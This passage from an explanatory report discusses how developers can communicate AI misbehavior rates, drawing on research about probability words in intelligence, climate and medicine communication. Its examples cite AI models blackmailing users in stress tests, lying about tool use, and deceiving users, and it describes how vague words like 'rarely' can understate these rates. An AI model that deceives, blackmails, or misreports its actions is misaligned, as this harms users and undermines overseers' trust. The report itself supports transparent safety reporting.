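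Climate scientists also came to separate confidence from probability. Before 2010, the IPCC defined its confidence levels numerically, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Its reports therefore had two probability scales with different words. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the panel's work and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The panel kept the words for confidence but removed their numbers, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010).

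Under the current rules, climate authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". They should give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and in that case they need not state the confidence level.

The two systems thus attach different assurances to similar words. When climate authors who follow the rules call an outcome "very unlikely", they have already judged the evidence to be good. An American analyst may call an event "very unlikely" on poor evidence, as long as the analyst says in a separate sentence that the evidence is poor. The British system is more like the American one. It has a separate rating of high, moderate or low, which depends on the information, the rigor of the analysis and how complex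 and changeable the subject is.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that climate authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. Readers may also struggle to tell the scales apart if trained authors do.

An AI safety report needs to distinguish a misbehavior rate from confidence in that rate, even for a simple count. Misbehavior in 1 of 10 runs and in 1,000 of 10,000 runs both give a rate of 10%, but the larger sample is much better evidence. Confidence also depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. Ten thousand runs of one scenario may justify high confidence about that scenario but only low confidence about ordinary use.

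A likelihood word can also describe a belief about a rate. Mastrandrea and colleagues let climate authors use these words for the chance that a quantity lies within a given range. A developer could similarly write, "It is very likely (90 to 100%) that the model does this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations." Here "very likely" expresses how strongly the developer believes that the frequency is below 1 in 1,000. If the developer wrote only "this is very unlikely," readers would have to guess whether the phrase described a degree of belief or a frequency.

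### The case against numbers

Analysts could avoid these problems with words by writing percentages. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in January 1976, when it began printing the probability that a judgment was valid in two of its major product lines. A history published by the CIA describes the trial as part of a struggle that was still relevant four decades later, when ODNI was revising Directive 203, which still requires words.

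One objection to percentages is false precision. The UK Government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest that they did. Kent had the same worry about his first table, which had 11 gradations.

A related objection is that the evidence may be too scarce to support any number. The InterAcademy Council advised climate authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. Kent's unmodified "possible" similarly let writers tell policymakers to prepare for something without pretending to know the odds.

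Fear of blame is a less respectable reason to avoid numbers, but probably an influential one. An analyst who gives an event a 20% chance will look wrong if it happens, although one in five such events should happen. Kent observed that analysts facing a difficult judgment look for wording that seems definite but frees them from responsibility for it. AI developers have a similar incentive, because a company that publishes a 1% blackmail rate gives journalists a number for a headline, while a competitor can avoid this by writing "rare".

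*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the objection about false precision on 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. If the exact numbers were arbitrary, rounding them should not make the forecasts less accurate. The researchers grouped the forecasts into bands like those that intelligence analysts use, replaced each forecast with one value for its band, and compared the accuracy of the rounded and original versions.

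Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This held for the bands recommended to US analysts, and it did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular way of scoring. The participants had no long series of similar events to calculate their answers from, so the result also weakens the objection about scarce evidence. Forcing everyone into seven bands discarded information that some forecasters had, though the result does not show that every forecaster's last digit is informative.

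The usual measure of accuracy in such work is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, one version is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is the penalty for saying *q* instead of *p*. Directive 203's "unlikely" band runs from 20 to 45%, so its midpoint is 32.5%. Rounding a true 21% to that midpoint gives a penalty of (0.325 − 0.21)², or about 0.013. Rounding a true 0.001% up to 3%, the midpoint of the lowest band, gives a penalty of only about 0.0009.

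By this measure, the first error is about 15 times as bad as the second. But the second is far worse for someone counting incidents, because it overstates the probability 3,000-fold. Over a million replies, that person would expect 30,000 incidents instead of 10. The tournament is therefore good evidence for precision in forecasts of world events, but the case for reporting very small misbehavior rates precisely rests mainly on arithmetic like this.

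The objections to numbers are also much weaker when the number is a count. The British argument is about judgments made without quantitative data, but an evaluator who reports 9 misbehaviors in 43 runs has such data. The result can be reported as "9 of 43 runs (21%)", since "20.93%" would be falsely precise. The objections remain serious for a developer's belief that no hidden, pervasive misalignment exists, because nobody can count cases of that. For such a belief, a band such as "5 to 20%" may be as exact as the evidence allows.

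Numbers also make it possible to check a judgment later. In Directive 203, ODNI gives this as a reason for writing clearly. A developer who forecasts a misbehavior rate of 0.1% in ordinary use can compare it with the rate observed after release. A forecast that misbehavior will be "rare" is hard to prove wrong because the word could describe many different rates.

### Scales made for small rates

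Medicine regulators have long needed words for rates well below 1%. The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics* (2009), which covers the official information for prescribers, sorts side effects into these bands:

- very common: at least 1 in 10
- common: at least 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10
- uncommon: at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100
- rare: at least 1 in 10,000 but less than 1 in 1,000
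- very rare: less than 1 in 10,000

Each boundary is a tenth of the one above it, so the bands group side effects by ratio, whereas the intelligence scales group probabilities mostly by difference. A rash is "common" if a drug causes it in 2% of patients and "rare" if the drug causes it in 0.02%, but both probabilities are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick.

The bands neither overlap nor leave gaps. A sixth label, "not known", covers side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data. The intelligence scales have no such label among their seven terms. Climate authors have to be warned not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

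The medicine scale keeps severity separate from frequency. "Very rare" means the same frequency for a headache as for liver failure, and within each frequency band, companies should list the most serious effects first under the guideline. Experiments suggest that many patients do not understand "common" as the guideline defines it.

The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a numerical scale with the same tenfold steps in *Nines of safety*, a 2021 blog post. Engineers already describe a service that works 99.9% of the time as having "three nines" of reliability. Tao extended this to risks in general, including fractions of a nine. If *p* is the probability of failure, the number of nines is

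N = −log₁₀(p)

A failure rate of 10% gives one nine, 1% gives two and 0.1% gives three. Cutting any failure rate to a tenth adds one nine, so reducing misbehavior from 1% to 0.1% is the same improvement on this scale as reducing it from 0.01% to 0.001%.

Nines also make it easy to account for repeated use. If failures are independent and rare, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is about *n* times *p*, so the number of nines falls by log₁₀(*n*). A model with five nines per reply has about two nines over 1,000 replies, which is a 1% chance of at least one failure. This approximation fails when that chance becomes large. Over 100,000 replies, it gives zero nines, or certain failure, but the actual chance is about 63%.

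The scale has drawbacks for publication. Few readers think in logarithms, and a higher number means less risk, which is the reverse of a misbehavior rate. The scale also makes high rates look similar. A model that blackmails in 50% of runs has 0.3 nines, and one that does so in 96% has 0.02. A test with no failures would give an infinite number of nines, so an evaluator would have to calculate the number from the highest rate that the test could not rule out.

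### Four rates on six scales

The next table places four misbehavior rates on each scale, using the narrowest main term that applies.

| Scale | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | Chances about even | Almost certainly not | No term | No term |
| US Directive 203 | Roughly even chance | Almost no chance | Below the lowest band | Below the lowest band |
| UK yardstick | No term | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance |
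| Climate likelihood scale | About as likely as not | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| European side-effect bands | Very common | Common | Uncommon | Very rare |
| Nines of safety | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

The intelligence scales separate 50% from 3% but barely distinguish rates of 3% and below. Directive 203's bottom band starts at 1%, so strictly it has no term for 0.1% or 0.001%. An analyst would presumably call both "almost no chance" anyway, which is also the term for 3%, a rate 3,000 times as high as 0.001%. The climate scale does a little better because it separates 3% from 0.1%.

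Most deployment rates reported so far are in this low range. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues reported rates of about 0.2% for lying about tool use and 0.0008% for extremist content. A British analyst would have to call both a "remote chance", and a climate scientist would call both "exceptionally unlikely". On the medicine scale, the first is "uncommon" and the second is "very rare".

The scales were not made for reporting AI misbehavior rates, and their coarseness is reasonable for forecasts. An analyst can seldom tell a 0.1% chance of a coup from a 0.001% chance, so a finer scale would only invite invented precision. But governments do distinguish between such small probabilities when they plan for disasters. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), one way for an event to qualify for the country's National Security Risk Assessment is evidence of at least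 a 1 in 100,000 probability in the next year. The yardstick would use the same words for a 1 in 100,000 chance and a 5% chance.

The medicine scale fails at the high end, because everything from 10% upward is "very common". That suits drugs, since a doctor may hesitate to prescribe one whether a side effect strikes half of all patients or nearly all of them. But in stress tests of AI models, much of the variation is in this range. Claude Mythos 5's 25.8% sandbox rate and Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate would both be "very common". If a developer cut a rate from 90% to 15%, the label would stay the same.

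### What a scale for AI would need

A scale for misbehavior rates could combine both traditions by keeping the medicine scale's tenfold steps up to 10%, adding a boundary at 1 in 100,000, and dividing the range above 10% at 50% and 90%. The resulting eight bands are more than the former analyst in The Cipher Brief thought anyone could use, but that complaint was about people judging which band an uncertain event belongs to, while an evaluator with a measured rate only has to look up the band. Eight terms may still be too many for readers to remember, so each report should print the range beside the word.

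The words on the scale should probably describe frequency, as "rare" and "common" do. Developers could then reserve "unlikely" and "likely" for degrees of belief, such as how probable they think it is that a model has a dangerous tendency that every test missed, which would help readers tell the two apart. The scale should also include "not measured", so that nobody uses the lowest band for a behavior that no one has tested.

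The right word also depends on the denominator. Side-effect bands generally describe rates per patient taking the medicine, but a misbehavior rate may be per reply. If a model misbehaves in 0.001% of replies and a customer receives 2,000 replies a year, the behavior is "very rare" per reply. Assuming the failures are independent, the customer has about a 2% chance of encountering it at least once that year, which is "common" on the medicine scale.

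The developer should also print the test conditions next to the word, since a behavior that is "very common" in a stress test may be "very rare" in ordinary use.

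## How readers interpret defined probability words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Suppose a developer defines "rarely" in an appendix as fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and then writes in the main text, "The model rarely deceives users." Readers who skip the appendix will interpret "rarely" in their own way, and those who read it may forget the definition.

Psychologists have measured how readers interpret these words by showing people sentences from official documents, mostly climate reports, intelligence forecasts and medicine leaflets, and asking what probability the writers had in mind. None of these experiments was about AI, but the leaflets resemble reports of AI misbehavior in that many of their rates are below 1%.

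### Climate reports

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

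One group saw only the words. A second group could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of official ranges. Two more groups read the combined format, which puts a range beside the word in the sentence. One saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

When the sentences contained no numbers, 47% of best estimates fell inside the official range. With the combined format, 59% did.

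Readers' estimates erred toward the middle of the scale. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, but readers who saw no number in the sentence gave it a median estimate of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". When the sentence included numbers, the medians were 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". Almost two thirds of readers who saw no numbers in the sentence put some of the words in the wrong order, as did half of those who saw numbers.

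The table helped only a little. Readers who could open it gave ranges for the four main terms that fell entirely within the official ones 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for readers who saw only the words. For "very unlikely", 52% of the readers who could open the table gave a range entirely outside the official one.

The test sentences may explain some of these errors. The researchers reworded four of the sentences so that each probability word was used equally often, and they ended up with one in which it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses the double negative could answer 90% instead of 10%. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same probability word.

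Readers paid attention to the width of the printed range. For "very likely", those who saw the official range typically gave a range 23 points wide, while those who saw the narrower range gave one 11 points wide. A developer who knows a rate fairly precisely can therefore convey this by printing a narrower range than the scale's.

*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) repeated the comparison in a national survey of Americans. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of the survey's best estimates fell inside the official range with words alone, 19% with a table and 30% with the combined format. On average, respondents put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, so the two words meant nearly the same thing to them.

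Respondents' politics and views on climate change affected how they read the words, but the combined format helped regardless of those views. People who already fear or trust AI may similarly interpret "rarely" to match their expectations, and a printed number would leave them less room to do so.

The largest test, reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could consult the table and the other read the combined format. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. On average, 27% of best estimates fell inside the official range with the table and 40% with the combined format. For "very unlikely", the share rose from 16% to 32%. Readers' interpretations were also more similar across languages with the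 combined format.

Wintle and colleagues note that participants in this study clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight, which explains why it performed poorly.

It is harder to explain why most readers gave an answer outside a range printed in the sentence. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, that respondents' own judgment of the event's probability may have influenced their answers. The way the IPCC states its ranges may also contribute. Readers have to work out that "less than 33%" extends to zero, and Wintle and colleagues cite research by Harris and others in which readers strayed less toward the middle when the text gave both ends, as in "0–33%". An AI developer can give both ends by writing "0 to 0.1%" instead of "under 0.1%".

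Organizations could also change the range assigned to each word to match how readers already interpret it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) derived new ranges from the numbers that Americans in the multinational study gave for the words on their own. In one version, "very unlikely" covered 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. They then tested these ranges on answers from other countries. The new ranges contained 50% of British answers and 45% of Australian ones. The official ranges contained 27% and 25%, even though these readers had seen the official table and not the new one.

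Part of the improvement comes from wider bands at the ends of the scale, since readers' interpretations are more likely to fall inside them. This approach also does little for small rates. If readers take "very unlikely" to mean anything up to 15%, a scale that follows their intuitions has no separate word for 0.1%.

### Four layouts for intelligence forecasts

Wintle and colleagues tested the ranges in Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the probability words, a second could click to open a table of the ranges, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

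Best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time with words alone, 64% with the table, 65% with the hover text and 82% with brackets. The next table compares these results with those for climate reports. Its first row has one figure for the first two conditions because Budescu and colleagues pooled them.

| Study | Word alone | Word with a separate table | Word with the range beside it |
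|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | 47% (pooled) | 47% (pooled) | 59% |
| Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu, multinational study | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The studies agree that putting the range in the sentence works much better than keeping it elsewhere. They differ on how many readers understand the word to begin with, but those figures are hard to compare because the studies use different scales. For example, an answer of 15% for "very unlikely" is correct under Directive 203, which defines the term as 5–20%, but wrong under the IPCC's scale. Wintle and colleagues also suggest that the directive's bands are less confusing because, unlike the IPCC's, they do not overlap.

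Their main measure was stricter, dividing the part that a reader's range shared with the official one by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%, out of a total span of 19, for an overlap of 53%. By this measure, the average was 32% for words alone, 39% for the table, 40% for hover text and 66% for brackets. However, precise answers can score low even when they are consistent with the official range. A reader who says 10–12% is entirely within it but gets an overlap of only 13%.

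Only 47% of the people who could open the table did so, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among these people, the average overlap was 44%, far below the result for brackets. These results suggest that a link or a glossary won't be enough for safety reports, many of which people read as web pages or PDFs.

Writers can adapt to printing numbers, despite a common worry that they will resist. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts objected at first, partly because the numbers might look calculated, but they got used to the practice.

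### Words, numbers or both

None of these experiments included a group that saw only a range, so they cannot show whether the word adds anything to the range. A later experiment with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States included such a group. It used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%.

Participants looked at the scale and then read about a humanitarian crisis threatening 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst estimated how likely it was that half of the civilians would die or, in another version, that half would survive. Some participants read the estimate as a word ("unlikely" or "likely"), some read only the corresponding range, and some read both.

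Participants who read only the word had just seen the scale, but their median answer was still at or close to 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely". The forecast's mention of "half" the civilians may have prompted some readers to answer 50%, but the other groups read the same phrase and did much better.

About 11% of the people who read only the word answered roughly 50% and gave no range, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Those who answered this way were no less numerate than the rest, so some readers may not translate probability words into numbers.

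The range alone worked as well as the combined format on all three measures of agreement. Adding the word therefore didn't improve readers' understanding of the number, but it did no clear harm either.

Readers can do well on all of these tests by copying. A reader who sees "60–90%" and is asked what probability the analyst had in mind can repeat a number from that range without thinking about what it means. The experiments are good evidence that numbers convey a probability more accurately than words, but they don't show that readers will worry more about a 50% blackmail rate than about a 1% rate, or make a different decision.

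### "Common" and "rare" on medicine leaflets

The medicine studies tested words for much lower rates. On the European side-effect scale, "common" means 1 to 10% of patients and "rare" means 0.01 to 0.1%.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials by two British research groups. Participants read a leaflet that described how often a medicine caused side effects, either in words or in numbers, and then estimated the probability of those effects. Estimates from people who read the words averaged 35 percentage points higher for "common" side effects and 10 points higher for "rare" ones than estimates from people who read the numbers.

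One of the studies involved 120 patients who took statins, which lower cholesterol. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its likelihood at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read a number. For a "rare" side effect, the mean estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

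The top of the "rare" band is 0.1%, so patients who read the word overestimated the risk at least 180-fold on average. Those who read a number still overestimated it at least 21-fold. These means can exaggerate the typical answer, because a reader's estimate can be far above 0.1% but at most 0.1 percentage points below it.

Patients also underestimated how much the two side effects differed in likelihood. The "common" band is 100 times as high as the "rare" band, but patients who read the words thought the common side effect was about twice as likely as the rare one. With numbers, patients thought it was about four times as likely. Numbers brought the estimates much closer to the truth, but patients still greatly underestimated the ratio between the two risks.

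Other studies have found the same compression. In a survey of 1,003 English adults described by Yang and colleagues, 81% took "common" to mean more than 1 in 10 when it described a mild side effect. That is the official meaning of "very common". When asked how likely they thought a side effect was, 45% called a "common" one likely or very likely, compared with 8% for "uncommon", 6% for "rare" and 4% for "very rare". Respondents clearly separated "common" from "uncommon" but made little distinction among "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare", whose bands differ by a factor of ten at each step.

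*Risk communication in clinical trials* reports a test in the opposite direction, in which participants saw a frequency and chose a word for it. For a side effect in 1 of 200 people, the most popular choice was "common" (45%), one step above the official term, "uncommon" (29%). For 1 in 4,000, the most popular choice was "uncommon" (34%), again one step above the official term, "rare" (24%).

The closest evidence on the word "rarely" comes from a study in general practice by Büchter and colleagues, in which people took "rarely" to mean 7.5% on average and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. If a model deceives users in 0.1% of conversations, a developer who honestly writes "rarely" could alarm readers, because anyone who takes the word to mean 7.5% will overestimate the rate 75-fold. If the true rate is 20%, a developer could use the same word dishonestly to reassure readers, who would then underestimate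 the rate.

Overestimation also changed what people said they would do. In the trials that asked, people given numbers instead of words were more willing to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and 0.4 points for "rare" ones. Readers were also more satisfied with the numbers, by about half a point.

Still, the number a person assigns to a probability word may not determine how much they worry. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, which used the English survey, concluded that people's estimates for the words had little if any effect on whether they expected side effects themselves. A reader might similarly tell a researcher that "rarely" means 10% and keep using the model without concern.

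The medicine studies also found a drawback to the combined format. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which some leaflets for the cancer drug paclitaxel gave a numerical band and others gave the same band with the official word. Adding the word raised estimates for every side effect tested, and four of the increases were statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with the NATO experiment, in which the word did no clear harm. The difference is probably that "likely" in everyday speech means roughly 60 to 90%, so the word and the number agree. But many readers take "common" to mean about a third of patients, which contradicts a printed band of 1 to 10%, and some readers settle on a figure between the two.

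On a scale for AI misbehavior, the word in a label such as "rare (0.01 to 0.1%)" would probably also raise readers' estimates, most of all at the small rates that developers report for ordinary use. A word with a number is clearly better than a word alone, but for rates below a few percent, the medicine trials support using the number alone.

### The direction of a word

Probability words also direct readers' attention either to an event or to its absence, and two phrases that do this differently can describe the same probability. "There is a small chance that the model will deceive you" makes readers think about deception, so a natural continuation is "because people can pressure it into lying". "It is unlikely that the model will deceive you" makes them think about honesty, so a more natural continuation is "because its developers trained it to be truthful".

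Psychologists call phrases such as "a small chance" positive because they draw attention to the event happening, and phrases such as "unlikely" negative because they draw attention to it not happening. The terms apply whether the event is good or bad.

A phrase's direction, positive or negative, can affect decisions even when readers agree on the probability it conveys. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read either that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of being effective or that it was "quite uncertain" to be effective. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read the positive phrase, although other participants had assigned the same probabilities to both phrases.

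People also disagree more about what negative phrases mean than about positive ones. In the study of Directive 203, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but only 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that positive phrases make readers think of reasons for an event, which may make it easier to settle on a number. They also suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events, since they notice what happens more than what doesn't.

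This is a problem for official scales, which mostly use negative words for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, Nature Climate Change, 2025) found that people thought scientists agreed less about a climate projection described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability". Readers apparently took "unlikely" as a sign of doubt about the science, although it described only the chance of the event.

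A safety report could cause the same confusion. If a developer writes that sabotage by a model is "unlikely", some readers may conclude that the evaluators were unsure or disagreed, when they had tested the model thoroughly and found a low rate.

"Rarely" also draws attention to the times something doesn't happen, which is why people say "rarely, if ever". "The model rarely deceives users" therefore sounds like praise for the model's honesty, while "The model occasionally deceives users" sounds like a warning. A developer and a critic could choose different sentences for the same 1% rate without saying anything false.

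A count reduces a writer's freedom to choose the framing but does not remove it. "The model deceived the user in 10 of 1,000 conversations" includes both the deception and its frequency. A writer could still report that the model was honest in 990 of 1,000 conversations, but readers can subtract to find the number of deceptive ones.

### Serious outcomes

Readers can take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990) found that the number people assigned to a probability word depended on how serious the event was and how common they thought such events were.

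An event's seriousness and how common it seems can push a reader's interpretation of a probability word in opposite directions. Serious illnesses tend to be less common than mild ones, so a reader who knows this may take "a slight chance" of a serious illness to mean a lower probability than "a slight chance" of a mild one. To measure the effect of seriousness alone, an experimenter has to vary it without changing how common the event seems. Harris and Corner did this in *Communicating environmental risks* (2011) and still found that people gave higher numbers for the severe events.

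Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that politeness causes part of this effect. *Tactful or Doubtful?* compared a doctor telling a patient that insomnia will "possibly" follow with a doctor saying the same of deafness. Readers can take "possibly" as a sign that the doctor is unsure or as a gentle way of delivering bad news. They more often assumed tact when the condition was deafness, and a doctor who is being tactful presumably thinks the condition is more likely than "possibly" suggests.

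Readers may also adjust in the other direction, reading a word as a lower probability than the writer meant. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag (2003), who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. A writer may choose a stronger word for a grave danger, and readers who expect exaggeration will discount it. Patt and Schrag speculated that this could lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

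Readers probably adjust a probability word up or down depending on what they think the writer wants. They may suspect climate scientists of overstating a danger, but they are more likely to suspect a company of understating its own product's faults. "The model rarely blackmails users" could therefore suggest a higher rate than "The model rarely saves files in the wrong format", because blackmail is worse and because the company has a reason to understate it. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI misbehavior, and readers' beliefs about how common AI blackmail is could reduce or reverse the difference.

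A report that uses the same probability word for blackmail and for a formatting error should therefore print the rate next to the word each time. Giving the rate limits how much the severity of an outcome can change readers' estimates of how often it happens. Readers may still worry more about blackmail, with good reason.

### When the unlikely happens

Analysts who fear blame when an "unlikely" event happens have some reason to.

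In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) gave people forecasts in words, numbers or both, told them that the outcome had happened, and asked how credible they found the forecaster. Forecasters who had used only numbers lost the least credibility, whether they had given a single figure or a range. When forecasters had used both, the number did not fully offset the credibility lost because of the word.

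Earlier experiments by the same three researchers suggest a reason. The researchers showed people how a quantity had varied in the past, such as the distance lava had flowed from a volcano, and asked for an outcome that was "unlikely". Many people chose a value higher than any that had occurred. They did so both when they saw the word alone and when a number followed it, as in "unlikely (20%)".

This error is the opposite of the one in the climate experiments. Readers asked to put a number on "unlikely" often choose one that is too high, but when asked for an outcome it describes, they may choose one that never happens. The same reader could therefore take "rarely" to mean 7.5% and still be outraged by the first case of deception.

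A widely used AI model will almost certainly deceive some users, even if it does so in only 0.1% of conversations. If the developer says only that the model "rarely" deceives users, each published transcript of deception will look like evidence against the claim. To dispute a stated rate of "about 1 in 1,000 conversations", a critic would have to show that deception is more frequent than that, and a single transcript can't show this.

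A developer could also abuse this protection by citing a published rate to dismiss a kind of incident that the rate didn't cover. For example, "We reported 0.1%" is a poor answer to a fraud if the tests covered only white lies.

### Rewriting the sentence

Suppose the developer who wrote "The model rarely deceives users" had found deception in 4 of 2,000 test conversations. The plainest replacement is "The model deceived the user in 4 of 2,000 test conversations (0.2%)." The past tense also limits the claim to what happened in the test. Readers would need further evidence to conclude that the model rarely deceives users in general.

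If a report leaves out "rarely", readers may remember 0.2% only as "it deceives people". Including the word could give them a better gist, but the medicine trials suggest that it would also raise their estimates. A comparison, such as the previous model's rate in the same test, may convey the size of the risk without using a word that many people already take to mean 7.5%.

If a developer's house style requires a probability word, it is probably safer to put the number first, as in "in 0.2% of test conversations (rarely)". In the lava experiments, participants mistakenly chose impossible outcomes when the word came first. Those experiments used a different task and larger probabilities, so they are only weak evidence about how to report a misbehavior rate.

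The combined format is still useful for degrees of belief, where there is nothing to count. If a developer judges that a hidden tendency to deceive is very unlikely, readers learn much more from "very unlikely (0 to 5%)" than from the words alone. The developer should print both ends of the range wherever the phrase appears, since at least half of the readers in the experiments never opened a table.

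## Percentages, frequencies, comparisons and pictures

A developer can write a misbehavior rate of 5% as "5%", "5 of 100 runs", "1 in 20 runs" or "no misbehavior in 95% of runs". Readers do not find these equally alarming, so a developer can raise or lower their alarm without changing the result.

### Reports on violent patients

The closest human parallel to a misbehavior rate is probably an estimate of how likely a psychiatric patient is to become violent. An expert makes the estimate, and someone uses it to decide whether to release the patient.

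Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists make and use estimates of a patient's risk of violence. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 back. In one comparison, some clinicians read an estimate that 20 out of 100 patients similar to a Mr. Jones would commit an act of violence, while others read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. According to a summary by the software company Turtl, twice as many clinicians refused to discharge him after reading "20 out of 100" as after reading "20%".

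Slovic and colleagues think frequencies bring more frightening images to mind than percentages do. A clinician who reads "20 out of 100" can picture 20 violent people, but "20%" is hard to picture. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) points out that, if this is right, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. An AI report that gives a count of blackmail attempts and then quotes one of the threats may therefore alarm readers with both the count and the quote.

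The clinicians also read case summaries and estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Those who answered with frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with probabilities. But when their estimates were the same, clinicians who had used frequencies rated the patient as a higher risk on a scale of "high", "medium" and "low". These categories therefore did not correspond to fixed numbers, even within one profession.

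The answer options also affected clinicians' estimates, which were lower when the scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect. Anyone who asks experts or readers to estimate a misbehavior rate should therefore include options well below 1%, which Wark's questionnaire for intelligence analysts lacked.

Jurors often hear an expert call a defendant "high risk" without giving a number. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019) tested several formats for reporting risk on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. The former jurors judged how likely a hypothetical defendant was to reoffend, which risk category he belonged in, and whether to release him. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of this research, advises experts to give both an objective estimate of future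 behavior and a plan for managing the risk, so that jurors do not overestimate it. An AI developer could similarly describe its safeguards alongside the misbehavior rate.

### Percentages and frequencies in health research

Research on health information gives less reason to worry about the choice between percentages and frequencies. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments, published through 2020, on presenting health numbers to patients and the public. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers 466 of the project's findings about single probabilities. Six of these compared a percentage with a rate such as "10 in 100". Five showed no difference in how large the chance seemed to readers, and the sixth came from a study that also changed the layout.

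This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for Mr. Jones. The six findings were about how large a chance seemed, and frightening images may affect worry more than perceived size. The two descriptions of Mr. Jones also differed in more than number format, because "a 20% chance" describes what one patient might do, whereas "20 out of 100" describes a group that includes 20 violent people. For misbehavior rates, "5% of runs" and "5 of 100 runs" both describe a group of runs, so the choice between them probably matters less.

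"A 5% chance of blackmail" is worse than either, because readers can't tell whether it means 5% of runs, users or companies. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for writers of patient decision aids, makes the same objection to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". It recommends saying that 10%, or 10 in 100, of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes every year.

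Ancker and colleagues found no study of which number format best helps people tell one probability from another, which is what readers of a report need to do with 1% and 50%. For now, report writers have to choose a format based on how it affects readers' impression of a single rate and how well it helps them compare two rates.

### Ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect

People sometimes judge a fraction mainly by its top number. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment in which people try to draw a red jelly bean from one of two trays, for example a small one with 3 red beans out of 10 or a large one with 30 out of 100. The odds are identical, but people tend to choose the large tray. Psychologists call this ratio bias. One explanation is denominator neglect, or giving too little weight to the bottom number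 of a fraction.

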